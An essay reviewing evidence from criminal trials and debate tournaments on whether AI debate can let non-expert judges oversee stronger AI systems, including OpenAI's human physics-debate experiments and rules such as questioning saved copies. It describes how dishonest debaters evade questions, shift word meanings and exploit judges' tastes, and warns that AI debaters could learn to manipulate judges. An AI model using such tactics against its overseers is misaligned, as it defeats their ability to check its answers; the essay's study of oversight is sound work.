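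Suppose the court above relaxed its standard and convicted 95% of guilty defendants and 50% of innocent ones. With 900 guilty defendants, it would make 95 mistakes overall instead of 200, even though it would convict half of the innocent defendants.

The judge in an AI debate usually has no reason to favour one debater and picks the answer that seems better supported. AI debate therefore has no counterpart to wrongful acquittals that result only from the high standard of proof in criminal trials. Wrongful convictions are more troubling for proponents of debate because they happen under a rule designed to favour the defence. A judge who only asked which side was more likely to be right would presumably convict innocent people more often.

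### How often judges and juries agree

Researchers need a second opinion on the same cases to estimate how often verdicts are right. In the 1950s, for their book *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in more than 3,500 American criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) partly repeated the study with data from Los Angeles, Phoenix, Washington and the Bronx. Judges recorded their view before they heard the verdict, and jurors and lawyers also rated the evidence.

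Leaving out trials in which the jury could not agree, the results were very similar, though nearly half a century separated them.

| | Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | Four courts, 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both for conviction | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Judge and jury both for acquittal | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Jury acquitted, judge would have convicted | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Jury convicted, judge would have acquitted | 2.3% | 5.5% |

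Judges and juries agreed in 80% of the earlier cases and 77% of the later ones, but because both favoured conviction most of the time, they would have agreed in 62% of cases by chance. South Korea introduced juries much more recently, and *Judge‐Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2013) found 91.4% agreement there over the first three years.

When American judges and juries disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient, a pattern that *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) also found. Kalven and Zeisel thought jurors felt free to follow their own values when the evidence was close. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that judges need less evidence than juries to convict.

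Agreement is not the same as accuracy, since a judge and jury can be wrong together. But the rate of agreement does limit how accurate they can both be, as the statistician Bruce Spencer (2006) showed in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*. Suppose judge and jury each have the same probability *p* of being right and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate *r* is

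*r* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Taking the larger of the two solutions gives

*p* = ½ (1 + √(2*r* − 1)).

If judge and jury agree in 77% of cases, their estimated accuracy, *p*, is about 87%. With Kalven and Zeisel's 80% agreement, it is about 89%. Spencer expected these figures to be too high. Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar may fool both, which raises agreement without making either more accurate. Judges may also be somewhat more accurate than juries, which would make the juries' accuracy lower still.

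Spencer then used ratings of the evidence in 290 trials from the four courts to estimate the two kinds of error separately. The juries convicted an estimated 25% of innocent defendants and acquitted 14% of guilty ones, yet only 10% of their convictions were wrong, the same pattern as in the imaginary court. These rates imply that roughly three-quarters of the defendants were guilty.

In a follow-up paper, *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (2007), Spencer estimated that 17% of the juries' verdicts were wrong, with 7% wrongful convictions and 10% wrongful acquittals. The judges would have been wrong in 12% of the cases, but almost all of these errors would have been wrongful convictions. The juries acquitted about 1.4 guilty people for each innocent person they convicted, far fewer than Blackstone's ten, though that ratio is very uncertain.

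These estimates are fragile because they come from a statistical model and the four courts were not a random sample. Researchers had picked two of the courts because of concern about deadlocked juries, and Spencer warned against applying the results to any other cases. Still, the estimates are mildly encouraging for the truth-advantage claim, since the side with the truth won an estimated 75% of the time when the defendant was innocent and 86% when the defendant was guilty. They don't show how much the lawyers contributed, because the jury might have done just as well by reading the evidence without hearing the speeches.

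The agreement studies also bear on the feasibility claim, because jurors who struggled to follow difficult evidence should disagree with judges more often in difficult cases. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign of this. Kalven and Zeisel also asked judges about civil trials, and *Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports that judge and jury agreed in 79% of personal injury cases, with no difference between easy and difficult ones.

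Jurors therefore seem to cope with complicated cases about as well as judges do. But judges are laypeople too when the dispute is about medicine or engineering. If two expert witnesses give the judge and the jury the same misunderstanding, the judge and jury will agree on the wrong verdict. A stronger test of the feasibility claim would compare juries' verdicts with the conclusions of independent specialists, or with answers established by other means.

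### What went wrong in the known cases

Critics of AI debate worry most that debaters will win by persuading people of something false. Many wrongful convictions have other causes, some of which would not apply to AI systems.

The best collection of cases is the National Registry of Exonerations (2025), a database run by three American universities. It documented its 3,750th exoneration since 1989 in November 2025. Its April 2026 report lists 97 exonerations from 2025, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013. That number will rise as researchers learn of more cases, just as the total for 2024 rose from 147 to 158.

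The National Registry of Exonerations records which factors contributed to each wrongful conviction. The table below gives each factor's share of cases, from the Registry's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), with the nearest equivalent in an AI debate in the right-hand column. Most cases have several factors, so the percentages add up to far more than 100.

| Contributing factor | Share of 147 exonerations in 2024 | Nearest equivalent in AI debate |
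|---|---|---|
| Perjury or false accusation | 72% | A debater invents a fact that the judge cannot check |
| Officials withheld evidence that helped the defence | 65% | One debater knows something the other cannot find out |
| Inadequate legal defence | 33% | One debater is much weaker |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 29% | A debater makes a false technical claim and nobody exposes it |
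| Mistaken identification by a witness | 26% | Both debaters rely on a faulty source |
| False confession | 15% | Both debaters rely on a faulty source |

The withheld evidence is the clearest case of a failure that has little to do with argument. Even a skilled defence lawyer cannot use a document they never see, and prosecutors had a legal duty to hand over this evidence. The pattern continued in 2025. In *Putting the spotlight on 'Official misconduct'* (2026), Harold Levy, a former newspaper journalist who blogs about forensic errors, quotes the Registry's breakdown. Officials had failed to disclose helpful evidence in 55 of the 97 cases and had tampered with witnesses in 42. Two copies of the same AI system with access to the same material would not have this problem, and neither side would be much better represented than the other.

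Some people in the Registry never had a trial. In Houston, scores of defendants pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before the laboratory reported that the substances were not illegal drugs. Their convictions are serious injustices but provide no evidence about debate.

False testimony is harder to dismiss, because cross-examination is meant to expose it. A man in Minneapolis told police he was certain he had seen Sherman Townsend running from a house after a break-in. No physical evidence connected Townsend to the crime, but the court convicted him in 1998. Townsend later met his accuser in prison, and the man admitted that he had committed the burglary himself and named Townsend to confuse the police. The accuser knew the truth, and Townsend's lawyer had no obvious way to prove it. An AI debater could be in the lawyer's position if its opponent invented a private experience or an unpublished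 measurement, which is why the 2018 proposal depended on debaters revealing only genuine evidence.

Cases involving faulty forensic evidence are probably the closest match to the questions AI debate is meant for, because jurors cannot check the expert's claims themselves. Such evidence was a factor in 39 (40%) of the 97 exonerations in 2025. Subramanyam Vedam was among those exonerated. Pennsylvania juries convicted him of the same murder in 1983 and again in 1988, and he spent more than 40 years in prison before his lawyers uncovered mistakes in the state expert's analysis of the bullet wounds, along with evidence that discredited a key witness. Such cases weaken the feasibility claim where jurors heard a real dispute between experts and believed the wrong one. Where the defence had no expert of its own, the jury was closer to the judge in a consultancy experiment, who hears a single adviser.

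The Registry's figures cannot be used to separate wrongful convictions caused by bad evidence or unequal lawyers from those caused by persuasive falsehood. A lying witness's testimony is both bad evidence and a persuasive falsehood, and the same conviction may also involve a hidden document and a bad defence lawyer.

The Registry does count dishonesty by prosecutors in court, but it recorded only eight cases in 2024 and seven in 2025. It has no category for juries misled by true statements. DNA can show that a witness identified the wrong man, and a police file can show that officers hid a report, but no similar evidence turns up years later to show that a closing speech gave jurors a false impression. The low counts are therefore weak evidence against critics' fear that debaters will learn to mislead with true statements.

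Judges' opinions also do not settle how much unequal lawyers affect verdicts. Kalven and Zeisel found that differences in the quality of counsel were only a minor reason for disagreement between judge and jury. But a weak defence may mislead the judge in the same way as the jury, and then the two will agree.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure in the laboratory

The findings so far all come from adversarial courts, so they cannot be used to separate the value of the contest from the value of the evidence presented in court. Comparing these courts with inquisitorial ones, in which a neutral official investigates and asks the questions, is difficult because the two kinds differ in too many other ways, including their laws and the training of their judges. In a laboratory, experimenters can plant a hidden fact and see which procedure reveals it.

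Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four earlier experimental studies, from 1972 to 2014, that compared how much relevant information adversarial and inquisitorial procedures revealed and how accurate the decisions were. One of these, *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000), found that the inquisitorial procedure was better at uncovering a fact that only one party knew, while the adversarial procedure was better when the other party had some clue to it. Guerra and colleagues pointed out that the earlier studies took the dispute as given and ignored the costs of a trial and the chance that the parties would settle.

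Economic models help explain why the answer might vary. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares two ways of estimating the truth from evidence that is costly to gather. An ideal inquisitor averages a neutral sample. An adversarial court sees only the most favourable piece of evidence each party could find and bases its estimate on the difference between them. Each party knows more than the inquisitor but shows the court only an extreme. Neither procedure was better in all conditions.

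If both parties search equally hard for evidence, their exaggerations can cancel out. But a party that can afford to search longer will tend to find more extreme evidence, which will shift the court's estimate in its favour. Demougin and Deffains's *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* reaches a related conclusion. In its model, the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower cost to society, but the inquisitorial procedure may still be preferable because each party's budget for investigation depends mainly on its own wealth.

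Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* is more favourable to adversarial procedure. In his model, an arbitrator can either investigate alone or hear from two self-interested parties. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. These results concern simplified decision-makers who draw the right inference from whatever they hear, so they leave out the possibility that a skilled speaker will mislead a real jury.

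Self-play would remove the differences in wealth and skill that cause problems in these models, since both debaters would be versions of the same system. But it would not supply a fact that neither debater knows, and an honest debater that cannot tell what its opponent is leaving out is in no better position than Townsend's lawyer.

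## What debate tournaments reward

A court's verdict can be wrong even if nobody ever finds out, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. Most tournament rounds have no such fact to decide, so critics who cite tournaments as evidence against AI debate focus less on wrong verdicts than on the habits debaters develop. Students learn the tactics that win, and over decades of competition some have learned to speak too fast to follow and to argue about something other than the topic. AI systems practising against each other could discover such tactics much sooner.

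Most of the evidence is testimony from former debaters, and much less comes from measurements by researchers. The debaters know the tactics from experience, but they chose to write about an activity they had strong feelings about, and they describe the rounds they remember.

### Winning without the better case

*The Wild World of Policy Debate* explains the tactics in most detail. It is the transcript of a talk by a former American high-school debater who, by some estimates, had ranked among the country's top 20. Policy debate judges are supposed to act as blank slates, with no views of their own about what is true or what counts as a serious argument. Suppose one team argues that its plan would prevent human extinction, and the other replies that extinction would be good. If the first team doesn't answer that reply, the plan's main benefit becomes a reason to vote against it, however absurd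 the judge finds the idea.

This treatment of dropped arguments rewards speed. Radiolab's *Debatable* (2016) dates the start of the resulting race to the 1960s. In it, Scott Harris, who directs debate at the University of Kansas, described how the race developed. One team presented eight arguments, its slower opponents answered six, and the judge decided the round on the other two. The slower teams then sped up to answer all eight, and their rivals responded by presenting more. Harris thought the race had in some cases gone "way too far".

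Debaters also shortened their evidence to make room for more arguments. They used to read out direct quotations, but eventually they highlighted a few words in each paragraph and read only those. Opponents once attacked the speaker in *The Wild World of Policy Debate* for using the word "reservation". Their source objected to the phrase "off the reservation", but they had shrunk "off the" to tiny type, which made the source seem to condemn the word itself. The speaker and a partner, then beginners, didn't notice. According to the talk, everyone knew that such clippings were poor evidence but accepted them because both teams used them.

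In a debate tournament, an argument with no chance of persuading anyone can still be worth making if it takes longer to answer than to read. One speaker's invented arguments included the claim that communication is impossible, because every message needs a confirmation, which is itself a message that needs a confirmation. It took 30 seconds to read, and a puzzled opponent might spend a minute answering it. Three such arguments would take a team 90 seconds to read and could use up three minutes of its opponents' eight-minute speech. A strong team would reply that people obviously can communicate, then move on within five seconds. The tactic works on teams that cannot tell whether a silly argument will become important later.

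Policy debate bars new arguments from the rebuttals so that teams can't introduce a case when their opponents have no time left to answer it. One speaker's team got around this rule by stating its main point early in language too obscure to attack, then explaining it plainly near the end and noting that nobody had answered it. In one case, the early version was a single sentence about the "death drive", the idea that people enjoy failing to get what they want. If the opponents didn't answer it, they had supposedly conceded that they enjoyed failing and so didn't really want to save the world.

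### Changing the question

A critique, which debaters spell "kritik", attacks the assumptions behind a case or the way the other team argues. If the affirmative proposes that the United States cooperate with China in space, the negative may reply that cooperation spreads global capitalism, which makes extinction inevitable, and may add that the judge should vote for whichever team does more to dismantle capitalism. If the judge agrees, the affirmative's eight minutes on space policy have almost no effect on the decision. Affirmative teams use a similar tactic when, for example, they support engagement with China by "engaging" with Chinese history.

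The most famous example is Ryan Wash and Elijah Smith's win at the 2013 National Debate Tournament, the main subject of the Radiolab episode. Irving and colleagues cited the episode only for its digression on the penalty for unanswered arguments. The rest follows Wash, who debated with Smith for Emporia State University, a small college in Kansas. The tournament topic was whether the federal government should increase incentives for some kinds of energy or relax restrictions on others. In the final, Wash and Smith argued instead about whether people like them, two queer Black men, could find a home in competitive debate.

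Wash first heard this argument at school, when an older debate partner, Marshana, told a judge that fast speech drove minority students away and that the required research favoured rich schools. An opponent told them to go down the hall to the poetry contest. Wash replied that being told to leave proved Marshana's point, and the judge agreed.

Emporia's opponent in the 2013 final, Northwestern University, argued that the affirmative should have to address the topic. It said that teams had spent thousands of hours preparing to discuss energy, and that it was unfair to make anyone argue against the statement that racism is bad. Wash and Smith asked how fair the contest had been before, if winning took a research team and expensive summer camps. The judges voted three to two for Emporia. Harris, who voted with the majority, took most of an hour to decide and later published an 11-page explanation.

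The students' complaint may well have been true, and it plainly mattered to the people in the room. Wash told Radiolab that debate has few rules and many norms, and that debaters must also be able to argue about what counts as on topic. But no one could learn anything about energy policy from the verdict. Someone who asked two AI debaters a question and got a round like this would reward one of them without learning the answer. Irving and colleagues suggested instructing the judge to pick whoever said "the most useful true thing", but that might not prevent this problem, since a remark about a different question can be both useful and true.

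### Playing to the judge

Many American tournaments let teams rank the judges in advance, and a program then assigns each team judges it ranked highly where possible. In *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, the speaker recalls favouring judges who already knew the team's arguments, because those judges needed less explanation. The speaker also found that repeating a claim in different words made people believe it, even when no reason was given.

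British Parliamentary debaters get almost no time to research a topic, but they can learn what their judges like. David Africa, who won a major international tournament and chaired its final as a judge the next year, described in 2026 how speakers picked up phrases such as "structural reasons" and used them incorrectly because judges rewarded them. A structural reason is one that lies in how an economy or an institution works, so it may well be stronger than a reason based on one person's choices. Once judges associated the phrase with strong arguments, speakers could attach it to weak ones. One former competitor said this was common from about 2019 to 2023.

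Jack McCordick (2017), who had debated for four years in high school, published an article complaining that competitive debate rewarded victory over truth. A reader who had judged for eight years replied that the judges were to blame. He said no rule made them give every argument equal weight, however ridiculous, and that he had decided his own rounds on rhetoric, logic and evidence.

American organisers went further and created new formats. According to McCordick, an executive of Phillips Petroleum, the main sponsor of the national high-school league, watched a policy round at the 1979 championship and could not understand it. His complaint led to Lincoln-Douglas debate, which put more emphasis on persuasive speaking. But debaters soon began speaking fast and using large amounts of evidence in that format too, and some stopped discussing the topic. In 2002 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN,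 pushed the league to add Public Forum, a format that any reasonably informed member of the public should be able to judge. Fifteen years later McCordick still found it the easiest format to follow, but its speed had "increased markedly".

Two formats were designed to escape a problem, and both moved back towards it. That is better evidence for the warning claim than any single strange round. But one American league ran all three formats, so its culture may be as much a cause as competition itself.

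### The 2021 argument over a debating championship

In 2021, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, argued at length about whether debating teaches people to reason well and whether the effective altruism movement should recruit debaters. The thread was not about AI. Organisers had run a British Parliamentary debating championship on effective altruism themes, partly to interest debaters in the movement.

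Oliver Habryka, who had spent weeks considering whether effective altruists should have their own debating tradition, posted a video of a very fast policy debate round. He took it as evidence that competitive debate had "very little defenses against goodharting and runaway competition effects". "Goodharting" refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. In debate, the measure is the judge's decision, which may no longer track the quality of the debaters' reasoning once they aim at it.

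In *All of DL's Comments + Replies*, DL, one of the organisers, replied that debating's value for finding the truth was largely separate from the value of reaching debaters. DL agreed that many rounds fail to find the truth, and blamed complicated topics and short speeches. Habryka disagreed about the cause. He wrote that he could make progress on a complicated issue in an hour with friends, but would expect an hour of competitive debate to leave him with worse beliefs than before.

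A former speaker and judge in British Parliamentary debating objected that Habryka was generalising from American formats. British Parliamentary judges decide as an ordinary intelligent voter would, and such a voter has no reason to reward a team for arguing about the institution of debating. He looked through recent world championship finals and found only one in which speakers came close to doing so, and its motion was that university debating had done more harm than good. He conceded that fifteen minutes' preparation produces arguments with little evidence, that judges sometimes reward crowd-pleasing lines, and that speakers rarely gain by admitting they have lost a point.

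A debater from Stoa, an American league, offered a different defence. Stoa and NCFCA, the Christian league whose advice to judges is relatively lenient about dropped arguments, use community judges, many of whom have no debating experience and react badly to fast speech and nonsense. In his experience, opponents did challenge the methods of the studies he quoted. He admitted that community judges can be biased, and that the leagues also differ from others in their religious outlook and in how closely parents are involved. Comparing the leagues therefore cannot isolate the effect of the judges, but it does suggest that assigning sides and awarding a trophy do not inevitably produce fast, obscure rounds.

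Habryka then watched four British Parliamentary rounds at double speed and thought they mostly confirmed his view. The most popular recording of a world championship debate worried him more than the fast policy round had, because the opening speaker used the audience's laughter to dismiss the other side. He wrote that fast talkers are at least obviously playing a game, while speakers like this one might come to believe what they were saying. The British Parliamentary debater had already rejected that fear, pointing out that debaters get their sides at random and have probably argued roughly the opposite before.

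### Do debaters come to believe their assigned side?

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) tested this question at four British Parliamentary tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions. Organisers assigned sides at random, so any difference in belief that appeared between the sides after the assignment must have come from having to argue for one.

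Debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, after fifteen minutes' preparation for each round, and after each debate but before the judges announced the result. For a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, for example, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. They also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking, and they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

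Schwardmann and colleagues paid for accuracy. If a debater gave probability *r* to a statement, the chance of winning a cash prize was

1 − (*R* − *r*)²,

where *R* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who believes a statement is 70% likely and says so has a 91% chance of the prize if it is true and a 51% chance if it is false, or 79% on average. Exaggerating to 90% would lower the average to 75%. Debaters therefore lost money by pretending to believe their own speeches.

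Before they knew their sides, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After the assignment they moved apart.

| Gap between debaters for and against the motion | After preparing | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that the motion's supporters win in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online tournaments only) |
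| Money for a charity on the motion's side, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 steps (could be chance) | 0.2 steps |

An hour of hearing the other side had no statistically clear effect on any of the three gaps, although debaters did listen. At the online tournaments, the average number of arguments they could give for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The gap in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters also shrank, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Debate, in which many speakers had to argue against their own political views, seems to have reduced political differences but not the differences created by the assigned sides. When Schwardmann and colleagues repeated some factual questions on the second day of the online tournaments, most of the effect of the assigned sides remained.

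So Habryka's fear had some basis. The British Parliamentary debater was partly right about top competitors, since the effect on factual beliefs was only about half as large among more experienced debaters, but the effect on their confidence was no smaller. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The effects were modest, about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. Judges at the online tournaments expected these effects and predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly.

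The study measured speakers' beliefs and did not test whether judges chose the right side. It is most relevant to experiments in which a person has to argue for a false answer. Human liars may give themselves away, as Irving and Askell feared, and a debater who has partly come to believe the false answer may do so less. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters whose views happened to fit their assigned side received slightly higher scores, which suggests that belief helps, but the result was too weak to rule out chance with any confidence.

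### From tournaments to AI debate

Africa now works on AI debate. So does Ethan Elasky, who ranked highly in Lincoln-Douglas at school and has written a book about the format. In 2026 both replied to another former debater's proposal to borrow policy debate's speech rules for AI systems. Africa thought that human formats show more about how AI debate fails than about its promise. In a few experiments he had run, debaters also seemed to learn what their judges liked.

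Some of Africa's worries have no close parallel among student debaters. He wrote that AI debaters tend to be too agreeable and too eager to accept the other side's points. Developers could train them to be more combative, but they might then become aggressive outside debates or learn to manipulate the judge. He added that some people he knew had become quite unpleasant after years of debating.

Elasky agreed that human debate is mainly useful as a source of warnings. He thought policy and Lincoln-Douglas, the formats under the most competitive pressure, had "degenerated to argumentative games" with hardly any fixed rules beyond two sides, speech times and a topic announced in advance. Debaters often ignored even the topic. Yet he enjoyed policy debate more than the kind aimed at lay audiences and thought it good for the students who did it. This makes his testimony more credible, since he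 had no reason to exaggerate how far the format had drifted. But he was responding to Africa's comments, so the two opinions are not independent.

### Wins on questions without answers

None of this shows how often the honest side wins at tournaments. Tournaments try to avoid the motions that could show whether judges recognise the truth. If a motion had a provable answer and every judge recognised it, the same side would win in every room, and organisers would regard the motion as a mistake and replace it with a more balanced one.

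Published figures on side bias from one tournament illustrate the difficulty. Supporters of the first four motions won 6, 12, 10 and 5 of the 18 debates in each round, or 46% overall. The most uneven result was 13 to 5 against a motion to regret the sympathetic treatment of villains in films. If every debate had been a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten for a single motion, and about one time in three for at least one of four motions. The figures therefore give little reason to think that any motion favoured a side. Even a much larger imbalance would be hard to interpret, because the winning side might be right or might only be easier to argue.

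Five experts split three to two in the 2013 final, so a different panel could easily have chosen Northwestern. But more agreement between judges wouldn't show that they were more accurate, because judges who all enjoy hearing about "structural reasons" will agree more often simply because they share that preference.

The best evidence on whether debate rewards honesty comes from small, checkable facts within a round. A team can expose a misleadingly clipped quotation by reading out the full sentence, so this kind of lie is easier to refute than to defend. Yet policy debaters mostly didn't challenge clipped quotations, because judges had stopped caring about them and each team relied on some of its own. This is only weak evidence against the claim that debate gives truth an advantage, since it comes from one speaker's account of one format.

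The warning claim requires only that competitors study what judges reward and then supply it, so it applies even when the questions debated have no correct answers. Testimony that competitors do this comes from several formats, and from people who liked debating as well as people who didn't. Some of the tactics would transfer badly to AI debate. Spreading, for example, would gain little under the rule Irving and colleagues proposed, since refuting one claim is enough to win. But stock phrases depend only on a judge having predictable tastes. A model trained to imitate human verdicts would have such tastes too, and AI debaters could practise on it far more often than any student faces the same judge.

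Community judges seem to keep debaters intelligible by not rewarding arguments they cannot follow. But they may also reject a correct argument because they cannot follow it, and on questions that only experts understand, the honest debater's case may be the harder one to follow.

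## Rules borrowed from trials and debate rounds

Researchers can change the rules of an AI debate in an afternoon, whereas American debate organisers waited years to learn whether a new format had ended an old habit. If the design claim is right, researchers can borrow rules from courts and tournaments and quickly find out which ones help. An early attempt to write rules for AI debate, at OpenAI in 2019, borrowed less from courts and tournaments than its vocabulary suggests.

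### Physics debates at OpenAI

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) wanted rules that would let non-experts get correct answers from experts. To explain why, *Writeup* gives the example of a company that pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and wrong answers. If no rules worked with human experts, training AI systems with superhuman expertise would probably be difficult too.

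Barnes and colleagues had people who knew physics debate before judges who knew little. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice fills the space that the cube had taken up below the surface. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

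Barnes and colleagues began with free-text debate, in which debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. Online workers judged the transcripts but tended to rush. The team then tried clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still did not work reliably. In later experiments, described in Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), would-be judges had to get five out of five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful readers who still needed the debaters' help. Courts screen jurors for bias but seldom test how well they reason.

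The main problem was that dishonest debaters could avoid the weak parts of their own arguments. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The liar pretended not to understand, then asked a question of their own. Judges lost track of which questions were still unanswered. Liars also did well when they chose how to break the problem down, because they could pick a misleading breakdown and make only true claims within it.

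Tournament experience did contribute something here. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worried that attacking and defending would not be equally easy, which policy debaters already knew from their own rounds. Barnes and colleagues therefore had both debaters build a case, attack the other's case and write at the same time. Their rules worked like this:

1. Each debater supports its position with two to four claims, using no more than 250 characters in all.
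2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection to its own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round. To make the test harder, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which one.
5. The debate ends at a fixed number of rounds, or when nobody challenges an objection. The judge decides the final round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

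Suppose a liar claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The next round might test the claim that five of them are no greater than 10, when only four are, and the following round the claim that two lie between 5 and 10. The judge then has only a few numbers to check. Courts also narrow disputes, since the parties can agree on some facts before the trial, but a jury weighs whatever remains as a whole.

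Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that exactly one debater was being truthful and helpful. A judge who caught one debater lying could then choose the other without weighing the two cases further. No court could give jurors this instruction, because both sides' witnesses may be lying or mistaken. Two AI debaters may also both be lying, but Barnes and colleagues argued that honesty would still be a debater's best strategy if it usually beats every kind of lie before such a judge. They were less sure how the instruction would affect training, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a debater little reason to become slightly less dishonest.

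### Questions to an earlier copy

Shorter arguments made ambiguity worse. In the example about primes, the liar could reach a total of five by counting three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two more between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, there are two, but the liar has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only one is 7. The liar can choose whichever meaning answers the objection.

Debaters also changed the meaning of a term partway through the physics debates. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The remaining ice does sink and push aside more water than the ice alone did before, but the iceberg as a whole, including the air, pushes aside no more than it used to. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone if the honest debater challenged the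 claim about displacement, and the ice and the air together if the honest debater challenged the spill. Explaining this switch within 250 characters did not work reliably.

Barnes and colleagues responded by letting debaters question a copy of their opponent, saved when it made the disputed statement. The copy is from before the later arguments, so it can't choose its meaning to suit them. A question can be up to 200 characters long, and the debater who asks it can show the judge the reply.

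In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater can point out that the ice can displace more water without making the water spill. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater can attack the claim that the iceberg sinks, because the air escapes. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can show the judge that it refused.

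A debater may ask the same question about ten times and pick which answer to quote, so a copy that keeps changing its story will probably contradict itself. But this also helps liars, because if an honest copy words its answer badly one time in ten, a liar who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting a bad answer to quote.

The rule is called cross-examination, but it has no courtroom equivalent. A witness at trial usually knows which side called them and which answers would help it. To limit this problem, courts may keep witnesses outside until they testify, so that they cannot fit their accounts to what others have said. In the United States, lawyers also question many witnesses under oath in depositions before a civil trial, and can read the answers aloud if the story changes. But a deposition contains answers only to the questions that someone thought of asking at the time. Unlike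 a human witness, a saved copy of an AI debater still knows only what it knew when it was saved, so it can answer a question that nobody thought of until much later without learning why it matters.

That also made the rule hard to test with people. One substitute was backtracking. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the original statement, settled its meaning and replayed the debate from there. This needed good faith, because a losing debater could keep forcing replays. Another idea was to use teams of two, with one member of each team waiting outside. If a team suspected that an opponent had changed an answer to suit the debate, the opponent's partner would answer the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. The challenger's partner would then guess which answer came from outside, and a correct guess would win the debate. Barnes and colleagues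 had not yet tried this plan when a reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should make a challenge.

Barnes and colleagues thought that questioning saved copies helped in several practical examples, but they gave no figures for how often judges were right with and without it. Their theoretical support was stronger. In a mathematical model where debaters have unlimited computing power, the 2018 game lets a judge with little time settle any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory, however long it took. With saved copies, the judge can also settle problems whose proofs are far too long to write out, provided each step is easy to check.

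Real debaters have limited computing power. The OpenAI work eventually stalled on long arguments containing a mistake that neither debater could find.

The rule may also make training less stable. A debater does better if its opponent, another copy of itself, cannot predict its answers, yet it has to agree with its own saved copies. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they cannot secretly agree on one. Barnes and colleagues thought such a game had no equilibrium, but the 2018 proposal depended on training reaching one.

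### Payments for extra rounds

In a later version of the rules, a random draw could decide which debater chose the subject of the next round. A liar could then return to the same question whenever it won the draw, and the debate might never reach a claim simple enough to judge. Barnes and Christiano's solution was to require a debater to give up a small part of its score for each extra round. After every round, each debater says whether it is willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If one is, it loses the points and chooses the next subject. If both are, a random draw decides between them.

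Suppose a debater must give up two points out of 100 to get another round. A debater who expects the round to raise its chance of winning from 60% to 61% should stop, but one who can raise its chance from 40% to 90% by exposing a lie should continue. Litigation costs money, so a rich party can afford delay more easily than a poor one. AI debaters would lose points instead, which matter equally to both.

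Barnes and Christiano also changed how debaters handle uncertainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says so, while a liar puts it at 99.99%. If the judge simply rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Using natural logarithms, the liar gains about 0.02 over the honest debater if the claim is true and loses about 5.3 if it is false. On average the liar loses

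0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.0001) − 0.98 × ln(0.9999 / 0.98) ≈ 0.09.

A debater who exaggerates therefore usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, and over many debates exaggerating doesn't help. But the method only works if someone can establish which claims were true, or if the judge's beliefs are a good substitute.

Most of these rules have only loose counterparts in trials or tournaments.

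| Problem in the debates | OpenAI rule | Nearest human practice |
|---|---|---|
| A debater evades questions | Each round narrows to one disputed objection | A trial judge can order a witness to answer |
| True claims create a false impression | A debater can make the overall inference the next subject | An advocate can attack the inference in a closing speech |
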